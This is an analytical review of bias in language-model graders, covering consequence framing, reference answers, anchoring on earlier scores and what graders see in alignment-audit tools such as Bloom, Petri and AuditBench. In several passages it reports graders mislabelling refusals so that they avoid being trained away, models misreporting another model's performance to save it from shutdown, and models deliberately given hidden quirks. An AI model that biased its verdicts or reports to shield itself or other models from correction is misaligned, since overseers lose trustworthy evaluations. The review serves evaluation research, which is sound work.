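R1's results are also incomplete. They cover about 3,460 of the 4,560 judgments it should have made under the three statements, including only 64 of 960 on MT-Bench, although the paper reports that every verdict was readable. The HarmBench results are nearly complete, so the missing judgments hardly affect the headline figure.

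### Consequences or just extra text

The baseline prompt had no neutral text in place of the stated consequence, so some of the shift could come from the presence of extra text rather than its meaning. In Tapwal and colleagues' study, even uninformative badges changed the graders' verdicts.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, added irrelevant details, such as version numbers and review notes, to the safety policy that graders applied to records of AI agents' actions. Between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, depending on the grader, with 35 changes toward UNSAFE and 8 toward SAFE. Some of these changes were ordinary inconsistency, since each grader's verdicts differed in 0.7% to 6.8% of comparisons between identical runs, even at a temperature of zero.

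*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that completely irrelevant context barely changed the accuracy of most safety graders. Neither study supports the idea that graders become lenient whenever extra text is added. But the two studies used different graders, and a version number is very different from an announcement in capitals about a safety audit.

The results for the three statements suggest that the graders did not respond to the particular consequences. Gupta and colleagues predicted that the threat of shutdown would make graders more lenient than the threat of retraining, and that the prospect of deployment would make them stricter, since approving a harmful model could then hurt millions of people. Neither prediction held. On HarmBench and WildGuard, the average shift was −2.2 points for retraining, −1.3 for shutdown and −1.2 for deployment. However, R1 did become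 stricter under the deployment statement on all four types of WildGuard answer.

The researchers suggest that training models to be agreeable makes them avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. A simpler explanation is that all three additions mention safety, which the baseline system prompt does not, and this may have changed how the graders interpreted the undefined word "unsafe". A control prompt with the same heading and a harmless statement, such as that the scores will be archived, would help distinguish these explanations.

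### The search of R1's reasoning

The researchers searched R1's reasoning for words that would show awareness of the consequences and reported no matches in 4,560 judgments. They concluded that inspecting a grader's reasoning cannot reveal this kind of bias.

The search covered about a dozen words and phrases, including "retrain", "decommission", "millions of users" and "my verdict will". It would miss a remark that the model might be taken offline, or that a harsh grade seemed unfair given the stakes. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much such a search can miss. The study covered 10,276 pieces of reasoning from models that had changed their answers to match a planted hint. A search for 38 patterns found acknowledgments of the hint in 74.4% of them. A panel of three language models then read the rest and found acknowledgments in about a third, which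 raised the total to 82.6%. For one model, the total rose from 37.5% to 67.4%.

Searches can also overcount. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may repeat a hint only to reject it. In Young's study, a grader that looked for evidence that the hint was a reason for the answer, not just mentioned, put the share at 69.7%.

A result of exactly zero is suspicious. The list also contained the everyday words "production", "consequence" and "permanently", and the phrase "I need to be careful". Thousands of passages of reasoning about dangerous chemicals and other harmful requests should contain some of these by chance. The search may have run on missing or incomplete text. A positive control, a test on reasoning known to contain the words, would have ruled that out, but the researchers do not report one. *Lie to Me* (2026), by contrast, checked its search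 patterns on runs without hints and passed the unmatched cases to language-model graders.

Even if the search worked, it covered only one of the three graders. The researchers did not search the one-sentence reasons that the other two gave for each verdict.

### Tests on newer graders

All three graders date from 2024 or early 2025 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. No one seems to have repeated the experiment on newer models, but Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran a related test with a better control in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. Ten were refusals to help with experiments meant to distress AI systems, and eight were refusals to work on mass surveillance. Graders had to say whether the model had followed the operator's instructions, so the correct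 label was always "non-compliant".

In the standard version, the prompt said that developers would use transcripts labelled non-compliant to train future models out of such behaviour. A reversed version said the same about transcripts labelled compliant, and a third version did not say how the labels would be used. The standard and reversed versions differ only in which label leads to this training, so extra text cannot explain a difference in verdicts between them.

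| Grader | Wrong labels, standard version | Wrong labels, no stated use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 22.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 38.9% |

In the reversed version, the share of wrong labels was 16.7% for Mythos Preview and 3.3% for Opus 4.8. The effect is several times larger than in *Context Over Content*, and it is much stronger evidence that a stated consequence can change a verdict. Each percentage comes from 90 gradings of only 18 transcripts, but sampling error could not plausibly explain gaps this large.

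However, the result applies to a narrower situation, in which the correct label would have led developers to train away a refusal that the graders' reasoning often described as right. There is no such conflict when a grader flags a harmful answer on HarmBench, since retraining should make the model safer. Lynch and colleagues also chose subjects where Claude models often object. Graders from other developers gave wrong labels in only 1.1% to 14.4% of cases in the standard version, but they might do worse on subjects chosen with them in mind.

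The influence was sometimes explicit in the newer graders' reasoning. In one case, Sonnet 4.6's reasoning included the words "If I mark this NON_COMPLIANT, it becomes a negative training example". The researchers saw only summaries of the reasoning, and they give examples but no rate. Still, a person reading these summaries could have caught at least some of the bias, although the search of R1's reasoning had seemed to show otherwise.

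A stricter definition of "non-compliant", which explicitly included ethical refusals, cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in 75.6% of cases, mostly because it declined to choose one. Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time under the same definition. With the original definition and an added option to decline, the Claude graders mostly declined, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of cases.

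Graders may also protect other models when no training is at stake. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that eight recent models sometimes acted to save another model from shutdown, in some cases by misreporting its performance. A replication on five of them, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. It found that four models protected a human employee who would be fired after a low score about as much as they protected another model, so the behaviour may not be specific to AI systems.

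## Graders given the intended answer or an expected score

Many grader prompts contain some statement of what the right answer or the right score should be. It usually takes one of three forms:

- A reference answer, such as "Canberra" for a question about Australia's capital, which the grader compares with the response.
- An earlier score for the same text, from another grader or a previous round.
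- An expected result, such as the average score of human participants or the outcome that the researchers predict.

If "correct" means "agrees with the reference answer", the reference answer is evidence, because changing it can change the correct verdict. An earlier score or an expected result is only a cue, because it has no bearing on which verdict is correct. Yet some graders disregard reference answers, and many shift their scores when they see an earlier score.

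### Reference answers that are wrong

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 graders deliberately false reference answers. They took about 3,450 questions from four datasets and had a model write two one-sentence responses to each, one with the true answer and one with a false answer. They paired each response with a true reference and with a false one. The graders had to check the response against the reference, so a false response counted as correct if the reference contained the same false answer.

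Some of the false answers were random answers of the same kind from other questions. For example, the reference answer for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* was changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. The others were plausible mistakes, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what makes up Iceland.

Every grader was at least 92% accurate with true references in the tests with random answers. Random false references lowered the accuracy of 11 of the 13 graders by 40 to 60 percentage points on science questions. Accuracy fell less when the false references were plausible or when the questions were about facts that change quickly.

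Lee and colleagues concluded that graders were relying on their own knowledge instead of the reference. As evidence, they found that accuracy hardly fell when the substituted reference was the answer the grader would have given. But their detailed results show that this explanation fits only some graders. The table gives the share of responses to science questions each grader accepted when the reference was a random false answer.

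| Grader | Accepted the false response that matched the reference | Accepted the true response that contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 15% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30% | 58% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47% | 77% |
| Qwen-3-4B (reasoning version) | 93% | 76% |
| Qwen-3-30B (reasoning version) | 94% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 8% |

Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B tended to grade by the truth rather than the reference. GPT-4o rejected nearly every response, as if a response had to be true and match the reference. Its grades were very consistent, although its 50% accuracy is also what random guessing would produce. The smaller Qwen reasoning model accepted most responses, whether they were true or only matched the reference.

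GPT-5 followed the reference almost every time, and its accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any dataset. According to the paper, larger models do not solve the problem, which is true within the Llama and Qwen families but understates how well GPT-5 did. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and current graders probably follow references at least as closely.

That makes an error in the answer key more dangerous. If the key were wrong, GPT-4o would mark down every model about equally, and the unusually low scores might alert the researchers. GPT-5 would instead reward any model that made the same error.

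On science questions with random references, instructing GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its loss of accuracy from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66 points. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the grader explicitly cited facts that contradicted the reference. These explanations were much more informative than those in Marioriyad and colleagues' study, where graders rarely mentioned the author labels that had influenced their verdicts.

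A grader should reject the claim that Mowgli's enemy is Bing Russell if asked whether it is true, but the graders here were asked whether the response matched the reference. Lee and colleagues point out that a good reference can contradict what a grader learned in training, for instance because the facts have changed since.

Graders' beliefs also affect their scores when there is no reference. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked models to rate arguments on rhetoric alone. The models scored a bare assertion that agreed with their training higher than a well-crafted argument that contradicted that training. In safety evaluations, graders often judge text on subjects where developers have trained them to take firm positions, so telling them to ignore those positions may not work.

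### Reference answers that are incomplete

Deliberately false references are rare outside experiments. Reference lists more commonly omit some of the right answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied this problem using 624 answers to factual questions. A grader that saw only the references accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 right ones, mostly because the references were incomplete.

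A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. In a separate sample from a public dataset, Feng and colleagues estimated that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect were correct, while about 4% of those marked correct were wrong.

These errors can bias a comparison if one model's right answers resemble the references more than another's. Suppose an old and a new model both answer 80% of questions correctly. The grader recognises 92% of the old model's right answers but only 84% of the new model's, which are more detailed or more up to date. Even if the grader never accepts a wrong answer, the observed scores are 73.6% and 67.2%, so the new model appears 6.4 percentage points worse. Hiding the models' names would not remove this bias, because the error comes from the answer key.

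Feng and colleagues found that incomplete reference answers reversed the result of a real comparison between ways of adjusting a model's stated confidence in its answers. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. When a program graded 141 answers by exact match with the references, the adjusted confidence seemed 0.239 points better than the original. By human labels, it was 0.103 points worse, with an interval from 0.033 to 0.166.

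The program had rejected 48 of the 115 right answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Every error therefore favoured whichever method expressed less confidence in a right answer. On a second set of questions, the adjusted confidence was 0.017 points worse by human labels, and the interval for that difference included zero. When the researchers pooled all 141 answers, none of the language-model graders they tested caused the reversal, though some favoured the wrong method within smaller groups.

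Their remedy is a grader called FactForm. It accepts a response that matches the reference unless it finds a material error, and otherwise consults a short factual note. A language model writes the note after searching Wikipedia using only the question, so the response cannot influence which evidence it finds. On newly labelled answers, FactForm's scores for right answers averaged 0.08 below full marks, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 below for graders that saw only references. It was at least as lenient with wrong answers, giving them an average of 0.07, compared with 0.03 to 0.07 from the reference-only graders.

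### Earlier scores

A grader may see an earlier score because a pipeline sends revised work back for another round, or because one grader checks another's verdict. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic and colleagues tested how such scores affect eight graders. They wrote 20 tasks in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions, and used one fixed answer of moderate to good quality for each. The graders scored every answer from 0 to 5 under three conditions:

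- No metadata: the grader saw the task, the answer and the rubric.
- Revision: the prompt added that the answer was a revision.
- Earlier score: the prompt added that the answer was a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score.

The previous scores were random numbers below 3.99, so they contained no information about the answer, but the graders were not told this. Scores of 4 or more counted as acceptance, so every previous score implied that an earlier attempt had failed. The researchers attempted 100 gradings for each combination of grader, task, condition and temperature, for a total of 192,000, and obtained 185,271 valid scores. The table compares the condition with an earlier score to the condition with no metadata.

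| Grader | Average shift in score (95% interval) | Change in acceptance rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 (−1.14 to −0.25) | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 (−0.46 to −0.36) | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 (−0.33 to −0.22) | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 (−0.30 to −0.21) | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 (−0.32 to −0.15) | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.001) | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 (−0.05 to −0.001) | +0.1 |
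| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.04) | +4.2 |

Scores fell clearly for five graders and marginally, if at all, for the other three. The intervals reflect variation across the 20 tasks, which matters more here than the large number of gradings. Averaged over graders, the shift was −0.05 for code review and −0.28 to −0.34 for the other task types.

The earlier-score condition also added the attempt number, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the score. It is also unclear whether graders move toward the previous score or merely become harsher when they are told of a failure. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 when told of a revision and 4.36 when given an earlier score. An earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9, which Kapetanovic and colleagues describe as a threshold-like response.

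Their own test of prompt fixes found a different pattern. On a summarisation task, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, so an earlier score of 1.0 would lead to a score nearly 0.8 lower than an earlier score of 3.9 would. This is ordinary anchoring, people's tendency to give estimates close to a number they have just seen. Each pattern comes from a single task, and nobody tested earlier scores above 4, which might make graders more generous.

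Warning the grader to disregard the metadata removed the link between the shift and the size of the earlier score on the summarisation task, but the average shift stayed about the same (−0.46 with the warning, −0.43 without). Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the average shift larger, at −0.63.

The researchers also used 441 real marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these errors when it couldn't see the classifier's label, and about half as many (25) when it could.

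The old classifier had labelled the other 219 messages correctly. When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a false earlier label for these, its accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. This time a warning worked well. With the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not GPT-4.1 saw the false label. A warning may therefore help in some settings, but a team would need to test it on its own task.

A grader can reasonably take an earlier score into account, since a real one is usually informative. But the two scores are then no longer independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct. This matters most if the first grader knew which arm each transcript came from, because a second grader who is blinded to the arm could still inherit the first one's bias through the scores. A blinded committee that reviews unblinded clinicians' verdicts has a similar problem.

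A grader's prompt can also include scores attached to example answers. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses the term "reference answer score bias" for a shift in grading caused by the score attached to a reference answer. A reference answer shown with its score serves as an answer key, but the score may also anchor the grader's own.

### Graders told the average human score

An expected result is a more direct source of expectancy bias than an earlier score, because it can give the grader the same number that researchers will compare its scores with. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* that their own grader prompt had given the grader such a number.

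The study tested whether AI models that can process images attribute intentions to moving shapes, as people do. Psychologists study this with short silent animations of two triangles. In some clips one triangle coaxes, mocks or deceives the other, in some it chases or follows the other, and in the rest both drift at random. Nine models saw 12 clips as grids of still frames and described what happened. Three graders scored each description from 0 to 5 for intentionality (how far it attributed mental states to the triangles) and from 0 to 3 for appropriateness (how well it fitted the clip).

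The researchers compared these scores with published averages for people. On the mental-state clips, typical adults had averaged 4.3 for intentionality and 1.7 for appropriateness, while autistic adults had averaged 2.9 and 0.5.

The original grader prompt contained the rubric and, for each clip, its type, a one-sentence summary of its script, and an expected score range based on the human average. For a clip with mental states, the range was "Expected Intent: 4-5". When the researchers audited the prompt, they judged the comparison with people to be partly circular, because any shift in the graders' scores toward the human average would by itself make the models look more human.

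The same graders scored the same descriptions again without the expected range. The table shows the results for clips with mental states. One set of descriptions came from models that saw plain frames, and the other from models that saw frames numbered in order. "Distance" is the straight-line distance between the models' average pair of scores and the human pair.

| Measure | Plain frames, human average shown | Plain frames, average removed | Numbered frames, human average shown | Numbered frames, average removed |
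|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | 2.33 | 2.25 | 2.46 | 2.31 |
| Appropriateness | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Distance from typical adults | 2.10 | 2.18 | 1.98 | 2.13 |
| Distance from autistic adults | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Models that scored highest on mental-state clips and lowest on random ones | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

Giving the grader the human average had raised intentionality scores by 0.08 points in one set and 0.15 in the other, about 4% and 8% of the remaining gap between the models and typical adults. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the change, and each average is based on only four clips, so the true effect could be somewhat larger or close to zero. The direction of the shift is consistent with expectancy bias, but the shift is small, perhaps because a description that mentions only movement gives a grader little basis for a high score.

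Zhang and colleagues call the bias conservative because it made the models look more like typical adults, and their main finding was that the models fall short of them. That is right for the shortfall. But the abstract also describes the models' profile as more than three times closer to autistic adults than to typical ones. For numbered frames, the ratio of the two distances is 3.1 with the human average in the prompt and 2.9 without it. The claim fits the scores the researchers rejected better than the ones they adopted, so the bias was not conservative for this ratio.

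After the change, the graders still saw each clip's type and script, but not which model had written the description. The researchers kept showing them the type and script because the human raters in the original studies had also known the script. The researchers don't call their procedure double-blind because the graders had this information.

The script is a legitimate answer key for appropriateness, because a grader cannot tell whether "coaxing" fits a clip without knowing what happens in it. But the grader could score intentionality from the description alone, because a description such as "the big triangle is trying to trick the small one" attributes a mental state whatever the clip shows. The grader doesn't need the clip's type for that score, and knowing it may lead the grader to expect high scores on mental-state clips and low ones on random clips.

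Showing the graders labels for the types of clip could exaggerate differences between those types. It matters less for comparisons between the nine models, because the graders saw the same labels for all of them. The comparison with people depends on whether human raters reacted to the labels as strongly as the graders did, and nobody has collected human ratings of these descriptions. The researchers could test the label's influence by having the graders score intentionality again without it. That would be close to the missing experiment on arm labels, except that the label here identifies the type of clip rather than the model.

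### Review bias in diagnostic medicine

Researchers who evaluate medical tests face a related problem. They measure a scan's accuracy by comparing its readings with a reference standard, which is a better method such as a biopsy. A radiologist who already knows that the biopsy found cancer may see a tumour in an ambiguous shadow. This effect, called review bias, makes the scan appear more accurate than it would be in practice, when no biopsy result is available.

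QUADAS-2, a standard tool for judging the quality of such studies, therefore includes a question about whether the people reading the test knew the result of the reference standard. The *QUADAS2 background doc* (2022) likens this question to blinding. A revised version, QUADAS-3, came out in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, it assesses the risk of bias in four areas: participants, the test under study, the target condition and the analysis.

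The bias can also run the other way, when the person who makes the final diagnosis knows the test result. Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, measured this version of the problem across 218 evaluations of tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number:

diagnostic odds ratio = [Se/(1 − Se)] × [Sp/(1 − Sp)]

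The diagnostic odds ratio was 1.3 times as high (interval 1.0 to 1.9) in studies where knowledge of the test result could influence the diagnosis. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a ratio of 4 × 4, or 16. Multiplying that by 1.3 gives 20.8, which corresponds to 82% sensitivity and specificity if both rise equally. At the upper end of the interval, both would be about 85%.

This effect is modest, and the evidence for it is weak because the lower end of the interval is 1.0 and the estimate comes from comparing separate studies. Other study flaws examined in the same analysis had larger effects. Studies that compared obviously ill patients with a separate control group had diagnostic odds ratios three times as high as studies of ordinary patients.

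Later comparisons with more studies have not found a statistically significant effect of blinded reading. But the diagnostic odds ratio may hide part of the effect. A reader who becomes quicker to call scans positive could have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 64%, and the ratio would still be 16. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* reports consistent evidence that giving readers other clinical information about the patient affects measured accuracy, but it does not report consistent evidence of review bias.

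The comparison with medicine is most useful when researchers check a grader against human labels, because the grader is then the test and the human label is the reference standard. If the grader has access to the human label, or the annotators see the grader's verdict before they decide, the two will agree more often and the grader will look more accurate than it is. Feng and colleagues avoided both problems. They sealed all the grader's scores before labelling began, and each annotator saw only the question and the answer and looked up the facts independently.

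### When an answer key becomes an expectation

Giving a grader a reference answer is legitimate if the score is supposed to measure agreement with that answer. The clearest cases are questions with a single answer that somebody fixed before seeing any responses. The reference answer should be the same for every arm, because one that differs can reveal which arm a response came from, as the constitutions did in Khursheed and colleagues' study. It also has to be correct, especially with graders like GPT-5 that follow it almost without exception.

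The intended answer creates an expectation when the score is supposed to measure something other than whether the response matches it. The script of a triangle clip helps a rater score appropriateness, but it can bias the score for intentionality. A correct answer to a physics problem helps a grader judge whether a response is right, but it could bias a score for how honestly the response expresses doubt. A grader given the correct answer may mistake ordinary confidence in a wrong response for deceit. Using separate calls to the grader, and supplying the key only for the scores that need it, would avoid this.

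Questions with many good answers are harder to classify. The reference is only one example of a good answer, so a grader that penalises every departure from it measures only how closely an answer resembles it. The same problem arises when a grader is given a reference summary alongside the source document. Feng and colleagues' results suggest accepting answers that match the reference but checking those that don't against independent evidence.

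In a study of a fine-tuned model, a rubric might list advice to mix bleach with ammonia as harmful. This is a key because it applies to any response from either arm. A note that the model has learned to give harmful advice, or that researchers expect a misalignment rate of 20%, does not help the grader decide whether a given response is harmful. A key that names a model's hidden behaviour is harder to classify because it can both define the behaviour and lead the grader to expect it.

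## What graders in alignment audits are shown

An alignment audit searches a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour. In an automated audit, one model typically questions the target model and another grades the transcript. Three open-source tools from Anthropic and its collaborators show their graders quite different information, and what graders see sometimes varies within a single tool.

Bloom measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour, while Petri checks for many behaviours at once. AuditBench tests whether an AI investigator can find behaviours that researchers planted in a model. Bloom and Petri usually compare target models, but AuditBench mostly compares auditing tools.

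| Grader | Does it know the behaviour sought? | Does it know the arm? |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom, test on model organisms | Yes | No, the revealing system prompt is hidden |
| Bloom, test of self-preference | Yes | Yes, it knows the target's identity |
| Petri | It has a general list of behaviours | The documentation does not say |
| AuditBench, strength of a planted behaviour | Yes | No |
| AuditBench, success of the investigator | Yes, as an answer key | Not directly |
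| AuditBench, quality of a tool's evidence | Yes | Yes, it knows the tool |

### Where the behaviour description enters Bloom

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a pipeline with four stages:

1. Understanding: a model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour, with any example transcripts, and writes a fuller account of how the behaviour shows itself and why it matters.
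2. Ideation: a model invents scenarios meant to bring the behaviour out. Each has a simulated user, a system prompt for the target and an example of what the behaviour might look like.
3. Rollout: a model plays the user and simulates any software tools. It stops after a set number of turns, or earlier if it thinks the target has shown the behaviour.
4. Judgment: a grader scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the target showed the behaviour. A further model, the meta-judge, turns the scores and summaries into a report on the whole set.

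Bloom takes in the description at the first stage and reuses the resulting account to keep the later stages on track. Its main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

The grader needs the description of the behaviour because it defines what to score. But the description also creates an expectation of that behaviour, since every transcript comes from an attempt to provoke it. In Bloom's sabotage test, the grader's input also includes the harmful side task the target was instructed to carry out and identifies Bloom as the source of the transcript. This information is given for every target, so it should distort absolute rates more than differences between models.

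The early stopping rule may give the grader a cue that is spread less evenly across the arms. If a conversation ends after two turns, the model running it may have stopped because it had already flagged misbehavior by the target. In one test with a limit of 25 turns, 45% of conversations ended early for this reason. A grader that detected the pattern would in effect have access to an earlier verdict, and these verdicts would be more common in the arm that misbehaves more.

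### Bloom with the arm hidden and with the target named

To check that Bloom's scores are valid, the researchers used model organisms, which are models deliberately trained or prompted to show a known bad behaviour. They wrote system prompts that gave Claude models ten quirks, such as flattery or a habit of defending inanimate objects. They then compared each organism with the same model without the prompt, using 50 transcripts per model and repeating the test three times.

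The organism's system prompt contained the same description of the quirk that the grader was using. If the grader had seen this prompt, it would have found an instruction to show the behaviour at the start of only one arm's transcripts. The researchers therefore blinded both the grader and the model running the conversations to the arm by hiding that text, which took only a software setting. The model running the conversations might otherwise have pushed the organism harder.

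The blinded grader gave clearly higher scores to the organism for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the organism did. They do not say whether they knew which model had written each transcript when they read it.

The test shows that a blinded grader can detect strong differences. It shows little about how the grader handles small ones, because models instructed to flatter people tend to do so conspicuously. The researchers also did not run the grader with the system prompt visible, which would have measured how much the redaction mattered.

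For self-preference, a model's tendency to choose options that favour itself, they did the opposite and told the grader which model it was grading. In a typical scenario, the target must pick the best of several research abstracts, one of which it supposedly wrote. Without that information, the grader can't identify the target's abstract and so can't judge whether the target favoured itself.

The prompt only needs to identify which option is the target's own. It could label option B as the target's, with codes replacing any model names in the transcript. Naming the target also reveals which model is being graded, and Claude Opus 4.1 was both the evaluator and one of the four Claude models under test. In the experiment on story elements, labelling a text as the grader's own raised the text's scores, so a grader that recognised itself here might also judge differently.

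The scoring rule leaves little room for a grader's expectations to affect the result, because Gupta and colleagues counted any choice of the target's own option as self-preference, whatever reason the target gave. Their ranking of the four models also matched the one in Anthropic's earlier assessment. The ranking was less stable when they changed how much reasoning the evaluator did (a Kendall's W of 0.38, where 1 means identical rankings), although Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every configuration.

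### What a correlation of 0.86 can miss

The researchers also hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and had Claude Opus 4.1 score the same transcripts. Spearman's rank correlation between the human and model scores was 0.86, the highest of the models they tried. The sample is small, so the rough 95% interval is wide, from about 0.7 to 0.9.

This is decent evidence that the grader can tell mild behaviour from severe. But it doesn't test whether the grader's errors differ between arms, because it pools all the transcripts and measures only how similarly people and the grader rank them.

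Suppose 20 of 40 transcripts come from a baseline model and 20 from a fine-tuned model, and the human scores for each model are spread evenly from 1 to 10. The grader matches the human scores on the baseline transcripts but adds two points to every fine-tuned transcript, up to the maximum of 10. The rank correlation between the grader's scores and the human scores is still 0.95. The human scores put 40% of each model's transcripts at or above Bloom's threshold of 7, while the grader's scores put 40% of the baseline transcripts and 60% of the fine-tuned transcripts there. A grader could therefore exceed Bloom's correlation and still report a difference of 20 percentage points between two models that humans scored the same.

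The selection of transcripts also inflates the result, because they came from across the range of scores. Transcripts that differ widely are easier to rank than the mostly harmless ones that an audit of a well-behaved model produces. The researchers had also refined the grader's prompt beforehand by studying mistakes that Claude models made, which they acknowledge probably helped those models.

The researchers labelled the transcripts themselves, working independently. They do not report whether they hid the target's name or configuration during labelling, or how many people labelled each transcript. If the people and the grader both expected worse behaviour from a particular model, their errors would agree, which would raise the correlation between their scores. The researchers examined the few large disagreements and found no systematic error, but this check can't detect a bias that the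 people and the grader share.

### What Petri's documentation establishes

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version is a joint project of Meridian Labs and the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute, and has more than 170 built-in scenarios and 38 scoring dimensions. Meridian Labs has also rebuilt Bloom on top of Petri. In *Petri Bloom*, the grader's rubric again comes from the description of the behaviour.

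Each scenario begins with a seed instruction. In Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor, the model that runs the conversation, receives the seed as its task, and the target never sees it. One seed asks the auditor to play a user at the start of a manic episode and "see if you can get the target AI to go along". The grader receives the complete transcript and the list of dimensions.

It is not quite clear whether the "complete transcript" includes the seed. Several details of the original version suggest that it does not. The documentation page *Scorer* describes the grader as analysing the conversation from the target's perspective, and the target has no access to the seed. The settings in *Scorers* include a prompt template with two slots, one for the dimensions and one for the list of scores. The seed and the target's name have no slots of their own, but either could still reach the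 grader as part of the transcript. Only the code or a logged prompt would show whether the seed is included.

For most of Petri's dimensions, the seed would be a cue. The original version had 36 default dimensions, and 13 of their definitions, including those for deceiving the user, leaking information and blackmail, contain the words "at its own initiative". To score these, the grader must know what the system prompt and the user asked for, which it can read in the transcript. The target never saw the seed, so the seed cannot make an action more or less spontaneous.

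Unlike the others, one dimension asks whether the auditor failed to set up a proper test, and the intended test is the natural standard for judging that. But as with the programming tutors in *ExplainRoute*, information that helps with one score could bias the others if a single prompt asks for them all.

*Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, a post by researchers who used Petri's grader, notes that the general "concerning" score draws on the scores for other dimensions. A cue that raised the deception score could therefore raise the "concerning" score too, even if the grader never applied the cue to that score directly.

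It is also uncertain whether Petri's grader is shown the target's name, though some dimensions seem to require at least the developer's. One such dimension, in *Core Concepts*, covers bias toward the target itself or its developer. A sample instruction has the target compare AI systems when a rival developer's product is slightly better. The grader can't score the result unless it can identify which product comes from the target's developer. The target may also give its name during the conversation, and the grader will then see it whatever the prompt contains.

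The number of branches in a Petri transcript is a subtler clue to which arm the target is in. The auditor creates a branch when it rolls a conversation back and tries again, and the manic-episode seed includes an instruction to do so freely whenever the target declines. The grader reads all the branches, including those the auditor abandoned. A more cautious model will probably produce more of them. This is legitimate evidence of how often the target refused, but it could also affect unrelated scores.

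Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compares models from several developers on 181 seeds, using two auditors and three graders: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Each target received 1,086 sets of scores. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall, and both come from developers that also supplied a grader. Using graders from three companies should partly offset any preference a grader has for its own developer's models, but the published averages pool all three graders, so readers can't check for that preference.

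Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises users to focus on differences between runs more than on absolute scores, because graders are fairly consistent within one rubric. This is good advice if the grader makes the same errors in every run. If the grader sees the targets' names or responds to their styles, the differences could be less reliable than they look.

The same page recommends using the grader's own ratings of audit quality to identify and discard audits that went wrong. A biased grader could then distort a comparison through both its scores and its influence on which transcripts are removed.

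### AuditBench and the true behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours include flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests. The researchers used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to stop the model from confessing it, which gave 56 models. In each run, an investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned one model with one of 13 sets of tools and then listed up to ten guesses about what was wrong with it. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and tools, or 11,648 in all.

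Three kinds of grader in this study need separate treatment, because each knows something different.

The grader that measures how strongly a model shows a planted behaviour receives a description of the behaviour and a transcript. The prompt includes the statement that the model "may or may not have a specific behavioral quirk". This wording is the same for the altered models and the original Llama, so the prompt does not reveal which kind of model produced the transcript.

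In an early version of the models, a mistake in the training data caused those with one type of training to continue past the end of their answer and write the user's next message. A scan found this in 20.3% of transcripts, nearly all from models with that training. Any grader that saw such a transcript could have worked out how the researchers had trained the model, even if the grader's prompt left that information out. The researchers later corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

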